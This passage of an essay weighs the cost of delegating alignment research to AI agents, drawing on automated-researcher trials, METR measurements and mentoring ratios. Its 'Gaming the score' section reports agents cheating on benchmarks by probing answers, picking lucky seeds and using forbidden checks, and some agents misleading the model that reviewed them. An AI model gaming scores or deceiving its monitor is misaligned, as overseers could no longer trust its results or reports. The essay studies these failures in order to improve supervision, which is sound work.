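The scores are a bigger obstacle to applying these results to alignment. After each attempt, the Researcher saw a score on validation data, which resembled the hidden test data that determined its final score. Someone studying whether a model will behave well in a new situation usually has to invent a measure of progress and may choose a bad one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop,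 and the 0.54 comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. But both models in this test built their own measures in almost every run, and the older model's often predicted the real score poorly.

Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeats of the same experiment, then ignored any later gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A supervisor who knew about this weakness could probably fix it with one line in the briefing.

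Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions with the help of another model and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the lack of novelty may reflect what people can do in 40 hours of computing more than a weakness of AI.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has run two trials in which agents do the whole cycle of proposing a method, coding it, running it and interpreting the result. In the earlier one, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The score was the share of the lost performance that a method recovered:

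(strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the people were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones, and the agents could ask for a score as often as they liked.

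Anthropic's later trial, described in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, covered ten known problems, including deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train each problem out of a small open model. Several benchmarks scored each attempt, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

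For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven of these problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The trial therefore shows that testing many ideas cheaply works well, but not that the agents had better ideas. At $4 an hour each, five agents cost about $128 for 6.4 hours, not counting the chips they used. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

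Neither price includes supervision, though both trials give some clues about it. The agents needed few instructions about how to do the research. Wen and colleagues found that the agents progressed faster when each had a different, loosely described direction, but a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas held them back. In the later trial, starting from a human researcher's idea made no noticeable difference. The benchmarks supplied most of the briefing, and people had to choose them, validate them and protect them against shortcuts.

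Wen and colleagues also say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. This is encouraging, but they don't report how many hours either would take, and they expect that agents trained only to get good scores will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. In the later trial, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before it saw any results, so that it couldn't make up a justification afterwards. The agents wrote 1,601 of these papers. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to read them all, so a supervisor would have to rely on the scores for most of them.

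### Gaming the score

The scores were not always reliable, because Wen and colleagues' agents found several ways to cheat, none of which the researchers had predicted. One was to change the answer to a single test question, resubmit and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Another was to train many copies of a model from different random starting points, keep whichever happened to score best and build on it. On a set of programming questions, agents ran the code to find out whether it worked, although they were supposed to learn from the weak model's judgements. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

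The later trial was harder to game. The agents submitted trained models instead of answers and never saw the test questions. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the code before each attempt and checked the records for cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of those eight attempts reached the top three for its problem.

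The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the agents and their monitor were the same model and may have the same blind spots. Anthropic also notes that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The people who redesigned the test were also supervising, and their work probably explains much of the drop in successful cheating.

### Whether the methods transferred

A method that works only on the benchmark is an escaped error if someone adopts it. Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods for judging chat responses and tried them on mathematics and programming. One worked on both and the other only on mathematics. They then tried one of the best methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough, but a supervisor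 who adopted it expecting a gain close to the original would have wasted her time.

Methods from the later trial transferred better. For all ten problems, they improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't worked on, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Improving results on a single benchmark did not produce general gains, so the researchers' choice of several different ones seems to have mattered.

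Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. Sonnet 5 was working directly on this score, so the released model may be further ahead on problems the score doesn't cover.

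### Judging what is worth doing

People chose the problems and the measures of success in both trials. Wen and colleagues think designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, as agents take over proposing and testing ideas. AI seems to be bad at designing them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

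*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research proposals. It measured how often a model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers across 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper estimates that a human researcher would agree with them 77% of the time.

The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong, so a model with unusual but good taste would score badly. It also leaves out many difficult choices, because the researchers first discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues then kept only strong preferences. Still, someone who let Fable choose her team's next project would agree with its choice only a little more often than if she tossed a coin.

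### Longer tasks and faster research

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. According to Newsroom America, METR's original data showed the horizon doubling every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measure with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

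By the break-even rule, delegating a task as long as the model's time horizon saves time if briefing and checking together take less than half as long as the task. This is easy to achieve when a computer can check the answer, but ordinary work is often harder to check and to explain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, as extrapolated from METR's data, with internal figures from AI companies. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Other people made these extrapolations, so the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but it does suggest that a supervisor should be careful about applying a benchmark's time horizon to her own work.

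METR also spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

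A company's pace reflects both the hours its staff save by using AI and the hours they spend supervising it. So if METR is right, delegating research to AI is worthwhile for Anthropic overall, even though some individual tasks probably take longer. This evidence is useful because nobody has to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

Outsiders can't check most of it, however, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. It's also unclear how much of the acceleration extends to alignment research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this part midway through. METR also found that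 AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

### Mentoring junior researchers

Alignment researchers already delegate to people with less experience. The MATS programme, for example, pairs people new to the field with experienced mentors, who typically meet them about once a week. If a mentor spends an hour each week in the meeting and another hour reading drafts and answering messages, then over a 12-week project she spends 24 hours supervising about 480 hours of work, or 5%. At the same rate, the 800 hours of agent work in Wen and colleagues' trial would need 40 hours of supervision.

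A mentor can supervise in so little time only if the junior researcher checks most of the work and brings the problems to the meeting. An agent that works all week on a mistaken assumption and reports success would need more of her time. But she can put what she learns about one agent's mistakes into written instructions for all of them, whereas she has to teach each new person separately.

A programme can take only as many people at once as its mentors have time for. A mentor with six spare hours a week can take three people at two hours each. This limit matters less over several years, because some of the people she trains will become mentors themselves. If each mentor trains three people a year and one of the three starts mentoring two years later, the number of mentors grows by about 62% a year, assuming none leave. If only one in ten trainees becomes a mentor, it grows by about 24%.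 A shortage of mentors could therefore slow the field's growth a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how many people stay and teach. The field may also run short of money or jobs before it runs short of mentors.

Anthropic's two trials and *TASTE* came at least partly from the company's fellowship programme, which gives people research projects and mentors. The agents' work therefore depended partly on mentors' time, which the agents' costs don't include.

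### Three tasks with invented numbers

The numbers in this table are invented because the trials don't record supervisors' hours. The table compares three tasks that an alignment researcher might delegate: running a known evaluation on a new model, designing a new interpretability experiment (one that looks inside a model to learn how it works) and interpreting its results, and arguing that a training method will stay safe in more capable systems. The totals include the expected time lost to errors the supervisor misses.

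| Hours, unless a percentage | Known evaluation | New experiment | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own time | 8 | 60 | 200 |
| Briefing | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| Checking | 1 | 15 | 30 |
| Delegate's success rate | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Break-even rate, ignoring escaped errors | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Share of faults she catches | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Chance of a fault in her own work | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Cost of an escaped error | 20 | 200 | 10,000 |
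| Total if she delegates | 2.6 | 62 | 3,870 |
| Total if she does it herself | 8.4 | 70 | 2,200 |

The simple break-even rule favours delegating all three tasks. With the errors that the supervisor misses included, delegating the evaluation still saves most of the supervisor's time, delegating the experiment saves a little, and delegating the safety argument is a bad mistake.

Whether delegating the known evaluation is worthwhile depends mostly on how often she will repeat it. The briefing takes only 0.6 hours per model because she spends six hours writing instructions and uses them for ten models. If she used them once, briefing and checking would take seven of the eight hours, the break-even rate would rise to 88%, and delegating would save her less than half an hour. Running all ten evaluations at once also makes checking easier, because she can compare the results and look more closely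 at any model that seems out of line. But a mistake in the instructions would affect all ten, so she should check the first run carefully.

Whether the supervisor saves time by delegating the interpretability experiment depends on how often the delegate succeeds. Counting errors that escape review, she breaks even at a success rate of about 52%. At 50% she loses about two hours, and at 80% she saves about 28. Reusable instructions can cover routine steps such as repeating each run to see how much the result varies, but she still has to explain what is new about this experiment. Parallel runs can show that a result is repeatable, but they don't explain what it means.

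She would do better to delegate only the coding and running of the experiment and do the design and interpretation herself. Suppose that coding and running take 45 of the 60 hours, that the delegate gets this part right 85% of the time, and that she can check it in five hours and catch four-fifths of the faults. The total then falls to about 47 hours, including the time lost to errors she misses, and she saves 23 hours instead of eight.

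For the safety argument, the decision depends on how many faults she catches and how much harm the others do. Delegating seems to save her 130 hours, but it leaves a 38% chance that she relies on a faulty argument, compared with 20% if she writes it herself. By Lijo's method, the decision changes when the loss from acting on a faulty argument reaches about 720 hours (130 hours divided by the extra 18 percentage points), or about 18 weeks of one person's work. If the loss would be greater, she shouldn't delegate the argument on these terms. A company that trained a powerful system because of a faulty argument could easily lose far more.

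She could try to catch more faults by checking more carefully, but the most serious fault may be an omission, such as a way that a more capable system could behave differently from today's models. To notice it, she may have to work out for herself what could go wrong and compare her reasoning with the delegate's. If this takes 180 hours, briefing and checking take 190 hours in total, compared with 200 hours to do the task herself, so the break-even rate is 95%. The AI's argument might still be useful as a second opinion, but it wouldn't save her time.

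Reusable instructions can list known dangers, but that helps little if the argument fails because of one nobody has thought of. Ten parallel arguments would give her ten times as much to read, and all ten might miss the same thing. She would also struggle to replace the table's 30% and 50% with real figures, because she may not find out whether an argument was right until someone builds the more capable system.
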